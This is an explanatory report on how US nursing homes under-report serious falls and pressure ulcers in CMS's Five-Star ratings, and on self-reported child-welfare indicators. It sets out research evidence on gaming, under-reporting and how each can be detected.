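# Gaming of Outcome Measures in Nursing-Home Ratings and Child Welfare

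## What do these ratings and indicators measure, and who supplies the numbers?

The roughly 15,500 nursing homes in the United States provide round-the-clock care for people who can no longer live safely at home and, for shorter periods, for people recovering from hospital treatment. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, rates each home from one to five stars and publishes this Five-Star rating on the Care Compare website. Child-welfare agencies, the public bodies that investigate reports of child abuse and take charge of children who cannot stay with their parents, are held to similar measures, usually percentages and deadlines. In both fields, the organizations being measured supply much of the data.

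### From a broken hip to a public number

Suppose an 84-year-old woman who has lived in a nursing home for two years falls and breaks her hip. A nurse finds her, and an ambulance takes her to the hospital, where surgeons repair the bone. Her injury leads to two separate records. One is the bill the hospital sends her insurer, which includes a diagnosis code for the fracture. Researchers use the term "claims data" for bills sent to public insurers. The hospital writes these bills to get paid, and it gains nothing from making the nursing home look good or bad.

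The other record is the home's own assessment of each resident, a standard form called the Minimum Data Set (MDS). The home fills it in at least once a quarter and sends it to CMS. The form has an item for falls since the last assessment, with separate counts for falls with no injury, lesser injury and major injury, such as a broken hip. A nurse on the home's staff usually makes the entry from the home's notes. CMS's computer system returns a report that flags faulty entries, but it cannot detect a fall that nobody entered.

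CMS uses the assessments to calculate the share of long-stay residents, meaning those with more than 100 days in the home, who had at least one fall with major injury. CMS's *Care Compare Five-Star Ratings of Nursing Homes* (2026) reports quarterly rates of 0.9, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.7 percent for Alice Hyde Medical Center in Malone, New York. CMS averaged these to 2.4 percent, against 3.3 percent nationally, and gave the home 80 points toward its quality score. Alice Hyde had about 113 residents, so a single broken hip changes one quarter's rate by roughly 0.9 of a percentage point. Because only a handful of residents have such falls, one unrecorded fall can noticeably lower the rate.

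Several people could correct the record when a fall is missing from a resident's assessment. The night nurse can write up the fall, and the colleague who fills in the assessment can read the hospital's discharge letter. The resident could say what happened, if she remembers it and someone shows her the form. Federal rules entitle her to see her own records, and her daughter could request them on her behalf, but the daughter would first have to know that the assessment includes an item on falls. The hospital's doctors have the X-ray but no reason to look at the nursing home's paperwork. State inspectors can compare notes with assessments for the residents they sample. CMS is in the best position because it often holds both the assessment and the hospital's claim for payment. Researchers who matched the two records have found many falls missing from the assessments. CMS still calculates the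 published fall rate from the assessments, although it intends to add claims to the measure, according to its *Quality Measures*.

CMS sends the home a preview of its ratings before publishing them. Alice Hyde's preview covered ratings due to appear around February 5, 2026, and gave the number of a helpline open to providers in the last week of January. Residents do not get a preview. On Care Compare, the daughter finds a percentage for the whole home and cannot tell whether it counts her mother's hip.

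### How CMS builds the stars

CMS rates every nursing home on health inspections, staffing and quality measures, and combines the three ratings into an overall one. The current technical guide dates from July 2026, but most of the rating method is older, and CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) describes it in detail.

**Inspections.** State inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year and stay for several days. A home gets penalty points for each breach of federal rules, depending on how severe and widespread it is. An isolated problem that could have harmed someone but didn't adds 4 points. Widespread and immediate danger to residents adds 150, or 175 if it also amounts to substandard care. CMS also counts the findings of complaint investigations from the past three years. Since July 2025 it has counted only the two latest routine inspections,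 weighting the newer at 75 percent and the older at 25 percent, as CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) announced. It then ranks homes within each state: the best 10 percent get five stars, the worst 20 percent get one, and the rest are divided evenly among two, three and four. Alice Hyde's 26 points put it in New York's three-star band, which ran from just over 22 to 38.

Residents and families affect the rating mainly through complaints, which have little effect on it. *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* (Peterson and Bowblis, 2023) reconstructed the inspection scores of 15,499 homes as of November 2017. The average home had 44.7 penalty points, 2.3 of them from complaint investigations. The Five-Star system does not measure resident satisfaction.

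**Staffing.** Six measures make up this rating, three of nursing hours per resident per day and three of staff turnover. Because some homes have sicker residents than others, CMS adjusts the hours:

adjusted hours = (reported hours ÷ case-mix hours) × national average of case-mix hours

Case-mix hours are the nursing hours that CMS's model assigns to a home based on the care its residents need. Alice Hyde reported 3.813 hours of nursing per resident per day. Its residents needed less care than most, so the model assigned it 3.388 hours, against a national average of 3.861, which raised its adjusted figure to 4.345. The reported hours come from the home's payroll. The number of residents and the level of care they need both come from the MDS, so the home's own assessments also affect its staffing rating.

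**Quality measures.** This rating uses fifteen measures, nine for long-stay residents and six for short-stay ones. Ten come from the MDS, which homes fill in themselves, and include falls with major injury, pressure ulcers, urinary infections and the share of residents on antipsychotic drugs. (Since early 2026 CMS has supplemented the long-stay antipsychotic measure with claims data.) The other five come from claims and include how often residents go to a hospital or an emergency room. CMS turns each result into points and the total into stars. Alice Hyde received 1,367 points, enough for four stars. A little over half came from the claims-based measures, and a home cannot earn those points just by how it fills in the MDS.

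CMS made these stars harder to earn in its July 2026 guide. It raised the thresholds by half of the average improvement in homes' scores between January 2025 and April 2026, according to the industry's largest trade association in AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh* (2026). The policy dates from 2019, and CMS had last applied it in January 2025, according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit providers. A home can therefore lose a star without getting any worse, as the accounting firm Plante Moran warned its clients in *CMS updates five-star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026). This is hard on honest homes, which face higher thresholds even if their competitors raised their scores by learning to fill in the forms more favorably.

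CMS calculates a nursing home's overall rating by starting with its inspection stars. It adds one star if the home has five stars for staffing and subtracts one if the home has one star for staffing, then does the same for the quality measures. The result must stay between one and five stars, and a home with one inspection star can get at most two stars overall.

A nursing home with three inspection stars ranks in the middle of its state. Five stars for staffing raise its overall rating to four, and five stars for quality measures raise it to five. CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* describes a five-star home as having "much above average quality", even though this home's inspection results were only average for its state. Alice Hyde also had three inspection stars, but it had only four stars each for staffing and quality measures, so its overall rating stayed at three. Before July 2022,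 four stars for staffing were enough to earn the extra star, and the same results would have given it an overall rating of four.

In *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) studied 1,219 Californian homes from 2009 to 2013 and found 125 that rose from three stars for inspections to five overall. Only four fell from five to three. They also traced one randomly chosen home through 2009. That July, its overall rating rose from three stars to four. The only other change was in its quality-measure rating, which had risen from one star to two based on the home's own assessments.

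Combining the ratings can also reduce the effect of a serious finding. CMS caps the inspection rating at two stars if inspectors recently cited a home for abuse that harmed a resident, or repeatedly cited it for abuse that could have harmed one. CMS notes that such a home can still have four stars overall if it gets top ratings in the other categories.

### Self-reporting in 2008 and today

CMS launched its five-star nursing-home ratings in December 2008. When CMS's *Design for Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2009) came out three months later, two of the rating's three parts relied on data the homes reported themselves.

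| Part of the rating | Source at the launch | Source in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections | State inspectors | State inspectors |
| Staffing | A form the home filled in at inspection time, covering two weeks | Payroll records the home submits every quarter; resident numbers and needs from the MDS |
| Quality measures | MDS for all ten | MDS for ten of fifteen, one of them with claims added; claims for five |

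Homes still report their own staffing hours under the payroll-based system that CMS began using for the ratings in 2018, but an auditor can check those hours against the wages the home paid. CMS gives one staffing star to a home whose figures fail an audit or that ignores an audit request. If a home doesn't record a fall in the MDS, the auditor has only the home's own notes to check, unless someone obtains the hospital's bill.

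Ratings on the self-reported parts rose in the early years. Han and colleagues found that the share of homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40 percent in 2009 to 60 percent in 2013, and the share with four or five stars overall from 35 to 55 percent. Inspection ratings hardly changed, but CMS grades inspections on a fixed curve, so their distribution could not have changed much whatever the homes did, which limits what the contrast can show. The rise could reflect better care, more flattering self-reporting, or both.

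### What hangs on the stars

CMS built the rating for families, and advises them to visit a home and talk to local advocates as well as check its stars. Many have little time for this because they often have to choose a home in the few days before a hospital discharge. The stars do seem to influence their choices. According to an analysis by Rachel Werner and colleagues, which Han and colleagues cite, the market share of one-star homes fell by 8 percent after the ratings came out, and the share of five-star homes grew by more than 6 percent.

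Hospital staff also use the stars when suggesting a home to a patient, insurers when deciding which homes to include in their networks, and lenders when considering a mortgage. Medicare normally pays for nursing-home care only after three days in the hospital, and groups of doctors and hospitals in one of its savings programs can skip that wait only for homes with at least three stars. Some states base payments on the underlying measures. Ohio's Medicaid program, for example, directly uses CMS's published antipsychotic figure in the quality payments it sets from July 2026.

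Han and colleagues found that California homes with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, while homes with five stars made $16.88. For a home with 100 residents, the difference is about $235,000 a year. These averages do not show that the stars cause the profit, because good management may lead to both. An owner who saw these figures would still have a reason to want the extra stars.

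### Child-welfare indicators

Child welfare has no single star rating that covers every agency, but agencies tend to count the same few things. They count how many assessments of a child's situation their social workers finish before the deadline, how many children receive the required visits, and how many children with a confirmed case of abuse suffer another confirmed case within a set period, often a year.

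The agency's own staff enter all of this data. Caseworkers record the dates of their visits, and managers sign off assessments, which ends the period being timed. The measure of repeat abuse also depends on the agency, because a second report normally counts only if the agency takes it up and confirms it. Outsiders also have less to compare the figures with, because a visit that never took place leaves no separate record like the hospital bill for a nursing-home resident's broken hip.

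### Terms for false and flattering figures

Under-reporting means leaving out events that should have been reported, whatever the reason. A nurse may have forgotten a fall, a hospital's letter may have been lost, or a manager may have told the nurse to keep the fall off the form. Researchers can measure under-reporting with the reporting rate, the share of events known from another source that the provider also reported. If hospital bills show 100 fractures and the provider's assessments include 60 of them, the reporting rate is 60 percent. The rate doesn't show why the other 40 are missing. To calculate it, researchers need a record made by somebody who gains nothing from the reported number.

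Gaming means improving a number without improving what it is meant to measure. It need not involve false reporting. The 2009 staffing form covered the two weeks before an inspection, and inspections took place at fairly predictable intervals. A home could have scheduled extra nurses for those two weeks, reported their hours truthfully, and then returned to its usual staffing.

Falsification is narrower. It means knowingly recording something that did not happen, such as a visit to a child that the caseworker never made. To prove it, an investigator has to show that the person knew the record was false, which cannot be shown from a low reporting rate.

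Goodhart's law underlies all of these: a measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

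One possible safeguard is the beneficiary, the person the service exists for, here the resident or the child. From here on, "contradiction" means that a beneficiary, or someone acting for them, shows that a report is false. That person must know the facts, see the report, and get a hearing from somebody able to act on it, and if any of these conditions is missing, the false report stands.

A nursing-home resident with dementia may not remember her fall, and her daughter may know about it but never see the assessment. If the daughter does see it and wants to complain, she may not know where to go, or may worry about how staff will treat her mother afterwards. Peterson and Bowblis note that few complaints need not mean satisfied residents, because residents may not know their options, may find reporting difficult or may fear retaliation. About a quarter of the homes in their study had no penalty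 points from complaints, and that score alone does not show whether their residents were satisfied. A young child in foster care may know that nobody visited this month, but she has never seen the database that records a visit, and she would not think to tell anyone.

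## How many serious injuries do nursing homes leave out of their reports?

Nursing homes fail to report roughly two in five of the falls that put a resident in the hospital with a broken bone or another major injury. The share was 42.5 percent for 2011 to 2015 and 43 percent for the year to June 2023. For pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying or sitting too long in one position, the share ranges from about a fifth to almost half, depending on which ulcers are counted. Researchers used similar methods for all of these figures, identifying injuries from hospital bills and then checking whether the nursing home had reported them.

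### From the hospital's bill to the home's form

In *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) ran what they believe was the first rigorous national check of any part of the MDS. They used Medicare hospital claims and nursing-home assessments from January 2011 to September 2015. The check would work as follows for the 84-year-old woman with the broken hip.

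1. Find the injury in the hospital's bills. Her bill must include a code for an accidental fall and a code for an injury that CMS classes as major: a broken bone, a dislocated joint, a head injury that altered consciousness, or bleeding under the skull.
2. Match the bill to the home's form. A nursing home has to fill in a discharge assessment whenever a resident is admitted to a hospital. The researchers use her Medicare number to look for one dated no more than a day before the admission. If they find it, they know that she was living in the home when she fell, and which home it was.
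3. Keep her in the sample only if she returned to the same home within a day of leaving the hospital. CMS has no such condition for reporting a fall. The researchers added it so that the home would have had every chance to learn about the broken hip.
4. Look at the item for falls with major injury on the discharge assessment. If the home entered at least one, the fall counts as reported. If it entered none, the fall counts as unreported.

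Only falls that make it through the first three steps count toward the reporting rate.

This test is lenient because a home has 14 days to complete the discharge assessment and can correct it later. When Sanghavi and colleagues also counted falls that homes entered on other assessments after the resident came back, the rate hardly changed.

Earlier audits started from the homes' own assessments rather than from hospital bills. In 2014 CMS compared assessments with medical records for up to ten residents in each of 25 homes that had volunteered. In 26 percent of the assessments it reviewed for falls, the two disagreed about whether the resident had a major injury from a fall. Sanghavi and colleagues point out that audits of this kind drew their cases from the MDS and so may have missed events that homes never entered. If ten residents of a home break a hip and the home enters six of them,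 an auditor who checks those six entries against the medical records will find them all correct and miss the other four, which an auditor who starts from the hospital's ten bills would find.

The bills have weaknesses too, since hospitals write them to get paid. About 90 percent of bills for injuries in those years included a code for the cause, so the researchers must have missed some falls. The missing codes probably had little effect on the reporting rate, because a hospital's billing clerk has no reason to leave out the code more often for falls that the nursing home didn't report. A resident might also have fallen in the hospital during a stay for something else, and the researchers would then have wrongly attributed the fall to the home. However, Medicare does not pay hospitals for the cost of such falls, and the data exclude unpaid claims.

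### Falls from 2011 to 2015

Sanghavi and colleagues found 150,828 major-injury falls that nursing homes should have reported. The homes reported 57.5 percent of them.

Homes recorded some of the other falls, but without a major injury. On the assessment form, staff first record whether the resident has fallen at all, and only then any injuries. Sanghavi and colleagues give the answers to the first question for four groups of residents. Weighting these by group size shows that homes recorded a fall of some kind in about 77 percent of cases. So out of every 100 serious falls, homes recorded about 58 as serious, another 19 or so as falls without major injury, and the remaining 23 not at all. The 23 may be too low, because some of the recorded falls could have been other, harmless ones.

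The residents in this sample came back to the home after the hospital had treated them, so the home had less excuse for not knowing about a broken hip, although a nurse may well not have known about it when the ambulance left. Sanghavi and colleagues leave open whether homes have trouble following the rules or downgrade injuries to protect their ratings.

Homes were much better at reporting falls that happened before a resident moved in. The form has a question about falls in the month before admission, and homes reported 94.3 percent of those that the researchers found in the claims, although staff had to learn of them from relatives and medical records. Homes may report less when somebody might hold them responsible, or they may have better routines for admitting residents than for discharging them. Many of these residents had also presumably come to the home to recover from the fall, which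 would make it hard to overlook.

If every home left out the same share of its falls, families could still use the published rates to compare homes. Sanghavi and colleagues tested this by calculating each home's 2014 fall rate from hospital claims and comparing it with the rate CMS published. The correlation was 0.22, where 0 means the two rates are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The fifth of homes with the most falls in the claims averaged 6.0 per 100 residents, more than five times the average of 1.1 in the fifth with the fewest. CMS's published rates for the same two groups averaged 4.14 and 2.65 percent, a ratio of about 1.6.

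Quality-measure stars differed even less between the two groups. In the group with the most falls, 75 percent of homes had four or five stars for quality measures, compared with 82 percent in the group with the fewest. That rating combines many measures, so there is no reason to expect it to follow falls closely. The weak link between the two fall rates is more troubling, though it also partly reflects differences in what they count. CMS's rate covers only long-stay residents and includes falls that did not lead to a hospital admission, while the researchers' rate covers all residents but includes only falls that did.

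Sanghavi and colleagues' results therefore apply to the most serious falls, which a home would find hardest to miss. Reporting may be worse for falls in general. Graham, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Minimum Data Set Fall Assessments in Long-Term Care Residents*, used a text-searching program to find falls in the clinical notes of 45,183 residents at 114 care homes run by the Veterans Health Administration. The MDS assessments recorded 30 percent of the falls the program found. This evidence comes from a short conference abstract about an unusual group of homes, and the notes were also incomplete, since about 23 percent of the falls in the MDS had no match in them.

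### Pressure ulcers from 2011 to 2017

Chen, Gleason and Sanghavi applied the method to pressure ulcers in *Accuracy of Pressure Ulcer Events in US Nursing Home Ratings* (2022). Doctors grade these wounds in four stages, from reddened but unbroken skin at stage 1 to exposed bone, tendon or muscle at stage 4. An ulcer is "unstageable" when dead tissue hides its depth. CMS's quality measures use stages 2 to 4.

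The researchers looked for hospital bills that listed a pressure ulcer and marked it as already present when the patient arrived. They again required a discharge assessment within a day of the hospital admission and a return to the same nursing home. They counted the ulcer as reported if the home had entered any ulcer on the assessment, even at the wrong stage.

People who cite this paper give quite different overall rates because it contains several, each with its own denominator. Chen and colleagues separated admissions where the ulcer was a leading reason for the hospital stay (listed among the first diagnoses on the bill) from those where it was listed further down as an additional condition.

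| Hospital admissions counted | Number | Share that homes reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ulcer a leading diagnosis, all stages | 114,729 | 77.6% |
| Ulcer a secondary diagnosis, all stages | 293,617 | 55.0% |
| Leading and secondary together, stages 2 to 4, short-stay residents | 173,043 | 70.2% |
| Leading and secondary together, stages 2 to 4, long-stay residents | 137,315 | 59.7% |

The paper's abstract gives only the last two rates. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) summarizes the same research as finding that homes reported 55 percent of pressure ulcers, which matches only the rate for secondary diagnoses. The top row is the best guide to how often homes leave out an ulcer bad enough to put someone in the hospital. Homes left out 22.4 percent of those.

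Most of the gap in reporting between leading and secondary diagnoses comes from severity, because the secondary diagnoses included many more of the milder ulcers, which homes report less often. Among long-stay residents whose ulcer was a leading diagnosis, homes reported 33 percent of ulcers at stage 2, 67 percent at stage 3 and 87 percent at stage 4. Even at stage 4, they entered no ulcer for about one resident in eight.

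Chen and colleagues also compared some homes' Medicare bills with the assessments the same homes sent to CMS. Nursing homes bill Medicare for short-term care after a hospital stay, and 42,467 of these bills listed a stage 2 to 4 pressure ulcer as a main diagnosis. The homes therefore knew about these ulcers, but in 7.3 percent of cases the home did not report one on any assessment during the resident's stay.

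For comparison, CMS's 2014 audit found the wrong number of pressure ulcers on 8.3 percent of 218 assessments. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to the audit that Sanghavi and colleagues made about falls.

Hospital bills are a less neutral source for ulcers than for falls, because a hospital can earn more by listing a stage 3 or 4 ulcer as a secondary diagnosis that the patient already had on arrival. CMS checked such bills against medical records and found that hospitals had wrongly coded about 9.5 percent of the ulcers as present on arrival. Some of the ulcers that nursing homes appear not to have reported in the second row of the table may therefore have developed in the hospital. The incentive does not affect the top row, where the ulcer was a leading diagnosis.

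CMS's published ulcer rates were little better than its fall rates at showing which homes were safer. Their correlation with the rates from hospital claims in 2014 was 0.32 for long-stay residents and 0.04 for short-stay residents.

### How homes differ

A national average of around 60 percent could mean that every home reports about 60 percent of its serious falls, or that some report nearly all and others very few. Sanghavi and Chen studied this in 13,179 nursing homes that operated throughout 2011 to 2017, leaving out the smallest tenth. The homes had reported 60.0 percent of long-stay residents' 98,669 hospital admissions for major-injury falls and 67.7 percent of their 39,894 admissions for stage 3 or 4 pressure ulcers.

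They then divided the homes with at least one serious fall into three groups by the share they had reported.

| Share of serious falls reported | Homes | Average reporting rate | Falls in hospital claims, per 100 residents | Published fall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50% | 3,928 | 33.0% | 1.2 | 2.63% |
| 50 to 80% | 4,927 | 68.4% | 1.5 | 3.51% |
| Over 80% | 3,813 | 94.3% | 1.3 | 3.71% |

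The homes at the top and bottom of the table had almost the same number of serious falls for their size. But the homes that reported a third of their serious falls had a published fall rate nearly 30 percent lower than the homes that reported almost all of theirs. Families reading Care Compare would have thought the homes with the lower rate were safer.

The 3,813 homes in the bottom row also show that a home can report nearly all of its serious falls under the existing rules and form. These homes had slightly more registered-nurse hours than the others and were more often in rural areas. Their ratings were slightly better for inspections and staffing but slightly worse for quality measures, where they averaged 3.52 stars, compared with 3.69 for homes that reported few falls.

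Chance probably exaggerates the contrast between the groups. The homes in the top row had six or seven serious falls each over the seven years, so one or two missing entries could move a home from one group to another. Some of the homes with rates of 33 or 94 percent will have been ordinary reporters that got those rates by chance.

How fully a home reports falls also doesn't indicate how fully it reports other injuries. In states where nursing homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their long-stay residents' pressure ulcers. Sanghavi and Chen connect this to the homes' racial makeup and to how often each kind of injury occurs. Because of this pattern, CMS could not simply estimate a home's honesty from its fall reports and adjust its other figures to match.

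### The Inspector General's count

All of the claims-based research covers the years up to 2017 and mainly residents on traditional Medicare, where the government pays the bills directly. About half of Medicare's members now belong to private plans under Medicare Advantage. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits CMS and the department's other agencies, has since studied more recent data and included these plans. Its earlier report, *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), found that agencies that send nurses to patients' homes had not reported 55 percent of the falls it examined.

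For nursing homes, HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) covers July 2022 to June 2023. The investigators found 42,236 major-injury falls that led to a hospital stay and had a matching discharge assessment. Homes had failed to report 18,369 of them, or 43 percent. (Another 628 falls had some other type of assessment, and the investigators set these aside.)

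HHS OIG's test was harder for the homes in one respect, because it did not require the resident to return to the same home. HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026) counts 1,911 deaths during the hospital stays that followed these falls. A home that never saw the resident again may not have learned exactly what the injury was. CMS still expects a home to update the assessment once it learns of a fall or finds that an injury was worse than it first thought.

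The share of serious falls that nursing homes failed to report varied widely by state. It was 21 percent in South Dakota, 24 percent in Vermont and 25 percent in North Dakota, but 60 percent in Nevada, 61 percent in California and 64 percent in Washington, DC. All of these homes fill in the same federal form, so HHS OIG suggested that some states may do better at training or inspecting homes. Geography could also explain part of the difference, since rural homes failed to report 31 percent of falls and other homes 48 percent. For-profit homes were the least likely to report falls.

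The national figure looks almost identical to the one for 2011 to 2015, but the two samples contain different mixes of residents. Homes report falls much less often for short-stay residents, who accounted for about a third of the falls in Sanghavi and colleagues' data and about 60 percent of the people in HHS OIG's. Among long-stay residents, the unreported share was 37 percent in the earlier study and 27 percent in the later one. Only long-stay residents' falls affect the star rating, so reporting may have improved for the falls that homes are rated on. The comparison is rough because HHS OIG defined a long stay by the number of days in the home, while Sanghavi and colleagues inferred it from the type of assessment the home had filed.

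HHS OIG then sorted the homes by the fall rate published on Care Compare. Homes with published rates of 0 to 2 percent had failed to report almost two-thirds of the serious falls in the hospital claims, compared with about one-third for homes with rates of 5 percent or more. The investigators concluded that low published rates are probably due to missing reports rather than fewer falls.

One large nonprofit home in New York had 13 serious falls in the year and reported three. Its published fall rate was 1.3 percent, against a national average of 3.4 percent, and it had five stars overall. It was an extreme case, but five-star homes in general were no better at reporting than the rest, leaving out 45 percent of their serious falls compared with 43 percent at one-star homes.

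Some of the pattern that HHS OIG found will appear whenever homes differ in how much they report. Leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate, so homes that underreport will tend to have lower rates even if they are no more dangerous than others. The finding is therefore weak evidence that homes with low rates have more falls, and HHS OIG did not claim that they do. It is still bad news for families, because the homes that look safest have the least trustworthy figures.

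HHS OIG could not say what the published rates would have been with complete reporting. CMS's rates include residents with other insurance and falls that did not lead to a hospital stay, and nobody has checked those cases against a second source nationally. The investigators also did not try to find out why homes left falls out.

CMS did not dispute the results. *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025), by its contractor RTI International, cites "substantial underreporting" as the reason for adding hospital claims to the planned new version of the fall measure.

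### How the more dangerous home can look safer

The averages from Sanghavi and Chen's study can be used to work out how far uneven reporting could mislead a family that compares two homes. Suppose that CMS's published rate depended only on how many serious falls a home has and what share of them it reports:

published rate = true rate × reporting rate

Suppose Home A has 5 serious falls per 100 residents and reports 94.3 percent of them, the average for the homes that reported the largest share. Home B has 10 per 100 and reports 33.0 percent of them, the average for the homes that reported the smallest share.

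Home A: 5 × 0.943 = 4.7 per 100

Home B: 10 × 0.330 = 3.3 per 100

Home B has twice as many serious falls as home A, but its published rate is about 30 percent lower. A daughter comparing the two on Care Compare would pick home B.

Home B looks safer than home A whenever its true rate is less than 0.943 ÷ 0.330 = 2.86 times home A's. If home A has 5 falls per 100 residents, home B could have as many as 14 and still look safer. Home A could avoid this by reporting fewer of its falls, which would gain it points under the current measure.

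Actual published rates differ less than this on average. The true rates in Sanghavi and Chen's high-reporting and low-reporting groups were similar, so if the formula held exactly, the high-reporting group's published rate would have been about three times the low-reporting group's. The actual rates were 3.71 and 2.63 percent, a ratio of 1.4. The published rates include falls that never appear in the hospital data, and homes may report those differently. Chance also makes the gap in reporting look wider than it is. After allowing for the small difference in true rates, a typical home from the low-reporting group could have up to about 1.3 times as many serious falls as one from the high-reporting group and still look safer.

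On that estimate, a family comparing two typical homes would still notice that one had twice as many falls as the other, but the reported difference would be much smaller than the real one. A home that consistently leaves out most of its falls, like the one in New York, would badly mislead them, and Care Compare gives them no way to tell which homes do this.

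## Is the misreporting deliberate?

When a nurse forgets to record a broken hip, the form looks the same as if her manager had told her to leave it out, so researchers can tell the two apart only by looking for patterns across many missing entries. If homes omit things on purpose, their errors should mostly help their ratings, homes with more money at stake should make more errors, and homes that hide falls should also hide pressure ulcers. If staff are careless, errors should be about as common on items that don't affect the rating as on items that do. On the evidence so far, incentives explain some of the missing entries, but probably not most.

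Missing falls make a home look better whether staff forgot them or hid them, so that benefit alone doesn't show intent. Researchers who start from hospital bills also cannot see the opposite error, where a home records a major injury that did not happen. It is more useful to compare what homes leave out when reporting it would hurt their rating with what they leave out when reporting it would not.

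### Stars and profits in California

Han and colleagues studied California homes from 2009 to 2013, combining the star ratings with the homes' financial accounts and complaints made to the state's health department. They first estimated how much each home could gain from its self-reported ratings. A home with three inspection stars could rise to five overall, and five-star homes earned $6.44 more per resident per day than three-star homes. The possible gain was $4.01 for homes with two inspection stars, $3.63 for those with four, $0.72 for those with one, and nothing for those with five.

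Homes with more to gain added more stars. In the simplest version of the analysis, each extra dollar of possible profit multiplied the odds of a better result by about 1.09. However, the rating formula would produce some of this link even if every home were honest. A home with five inspection stars has nothing to gain and cannot go up, while a home with three has the most to gain and can go up by two. Following the same homes over time does not solve the problem, because a new inspection rating changes both the possible profit and the possible rise. Han and colleagues also found no clear effect of competition, although homes with more competitors within ten miles might be expected to try harder for stars.

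They then checked whether inspectors also saw improvement in the homes that reported it. The self-reported ratings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with inspection ratings from the same year, and −0.094 with those from the next year. These results are consistent with misreporting, but they could also arise because the ratings cover different things. Even the two self-reported ratings, for staffing and quality measures, had a correlation of only about 0.2 with each other.

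Han and colleagues' best evidence came from complaints. If the stars a home gained through self-reporting reflect better care, it should receive fewer complaints than homes that did equally well in inspections but gained no stars. This table shows the average number of complaints per home.

| Inspection stars | 1 star overall | 2 stars overall | 3 stars overall | 4 stars overall | 5 stars overall |
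| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 8.4 | – |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | – | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | – | – | 6.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Among homes with four stars overall, those with five inspection stars averaged 2.2 complaints and those that had climbed from two inspection stars averaged 8.4, though families would have seen the same overall rating on both. Among homes with the same inspection rating, complaints generally differed little with the number of extra stars. Homes with three inspection stars averaged 4.6 complaints if they stayed at three overall and 4.1 if they rose to five, and the differences among these homes were not statistically significant. The exception was homes with four inspection stars, where those that gained a fifth star overall had significantly fewer complaints. For that group, the self-reported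 ratings seem to have contained some real information.

Complaints are an imperfect check on the ratings. Han and colleagues counted them per home rather than per resident, so a large home would tend to have more, and they could not distinguish a complaint about cold food from one about a medical error. Some complaints had already counted toward the inspection rating, which would make inspections look like a better predictor than they are. This overlap was partial because the state's data also included complaints that never reached CMS.

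### How Han and colleagues identified likely inflators

To estimate how many homes had inflated their ratings, Han and colleagues needed a group they could treat as honest. They chose homes whose overall rating had not risen above their inspection rating and whose complaints were below the median for homes with similar self-reported ratings. They classified each home separately for each year, which gave them 1,345 yearly records treated as honest and 3,033 others.

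Using only the honest records, they fitted a model that predicted a home's overall star rating from its size, ownership, possible profit, nearby competitors and a few other traits. They then used the model to calculate the highest rating that each of the other 3,033 records could plausibly have, and labeled a record a likely inflator if its actual rating was higher. They found 184 likely inflators (6 percent) with a 95 percent confidence interval and 379 (12.5 percent) with a less strict 90 percent interval.

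The likely inflators make up about 4 to 9 percent of all 4,378 records. The figures above are higher because they are shares of only 3,033 records, which exclude the honest group, but people often quote them as shares of all homes. *Misleading scores detected in the federal nursing home rating system*, a Brookings summary by one of the researchers, gives 6 to 12 percent of the homes in the study. *Nursing Homes Gaming System to Improve Medicare Star Ratings* (Hellegaard, 2018), a university news article, gives at least 6 percent of homes.

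Even that range depends heavily on how Han and colleagues defined honesty. A home that hired more nurses, reported them truthfully and earned an extra star could not be in the honest group. The model would compare it with homes that had gained nothing, and might label it an inflator. A home could also falsify its figures and escape the label if its rating stayed within the plausible range. The true share of inflators could therefore be higher or lower.

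Han and colleagues also found that likely inflators tended to be larger, for-profit homes that stood to gain more. This is weaker evidence of a motive than it sounds, because homes with those traits had lower ratings among the honest records. The model therefore predicted lower ratings for them, and they needed fewer stars to exceed its prediction.

Homes also reported their own staffing in those years, on the old two-week form. Some likely inflators may therefore have raised their staffing rating without hiding any injuries, and some may have done so without entering false data. Han and colleagues could not separate these cases, and they acknowledge that they inferred inflation from overall patterns. Their estimate does not apply to today's ratings, because CMS now takes staffing hours from payroll records.

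### Ownership, size and location

If profit drives under-reporting, for-profit homes should under-report more than other homes. HHS OIG found that they did. In the year to June 2023, for-profit homes did not report 45 percent of the serious falls that appeared in hospital claims, compared with 39 percent for nonprofit homes and 33 percent for government homes. Chain homes did not report 45 percent, compared with 41 percent for independent homes.

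Size explains little of the 12-point gap between for-profit and government homes. Homes with 90 beds or fewer left out 42 percent of their falls, and homes with more than 160 beds left out 45 percent. Even if every government home were small and every for-profit home very large, size would account for only about 3 of the 12 points.

Location could matter much more, because rural homes left out 31 percent and other homes 48 percent. For location alone to explain the differences HHS OIG found between ownership types, about 88 percent of the falls in government homes would have to be in rural areas, compared with about 18 percent of those in for-profit homes. The real difference is unlikely to be quite that large, but nobody can check this from the report because HHS OIG did not publish figures for ownership and location combined.

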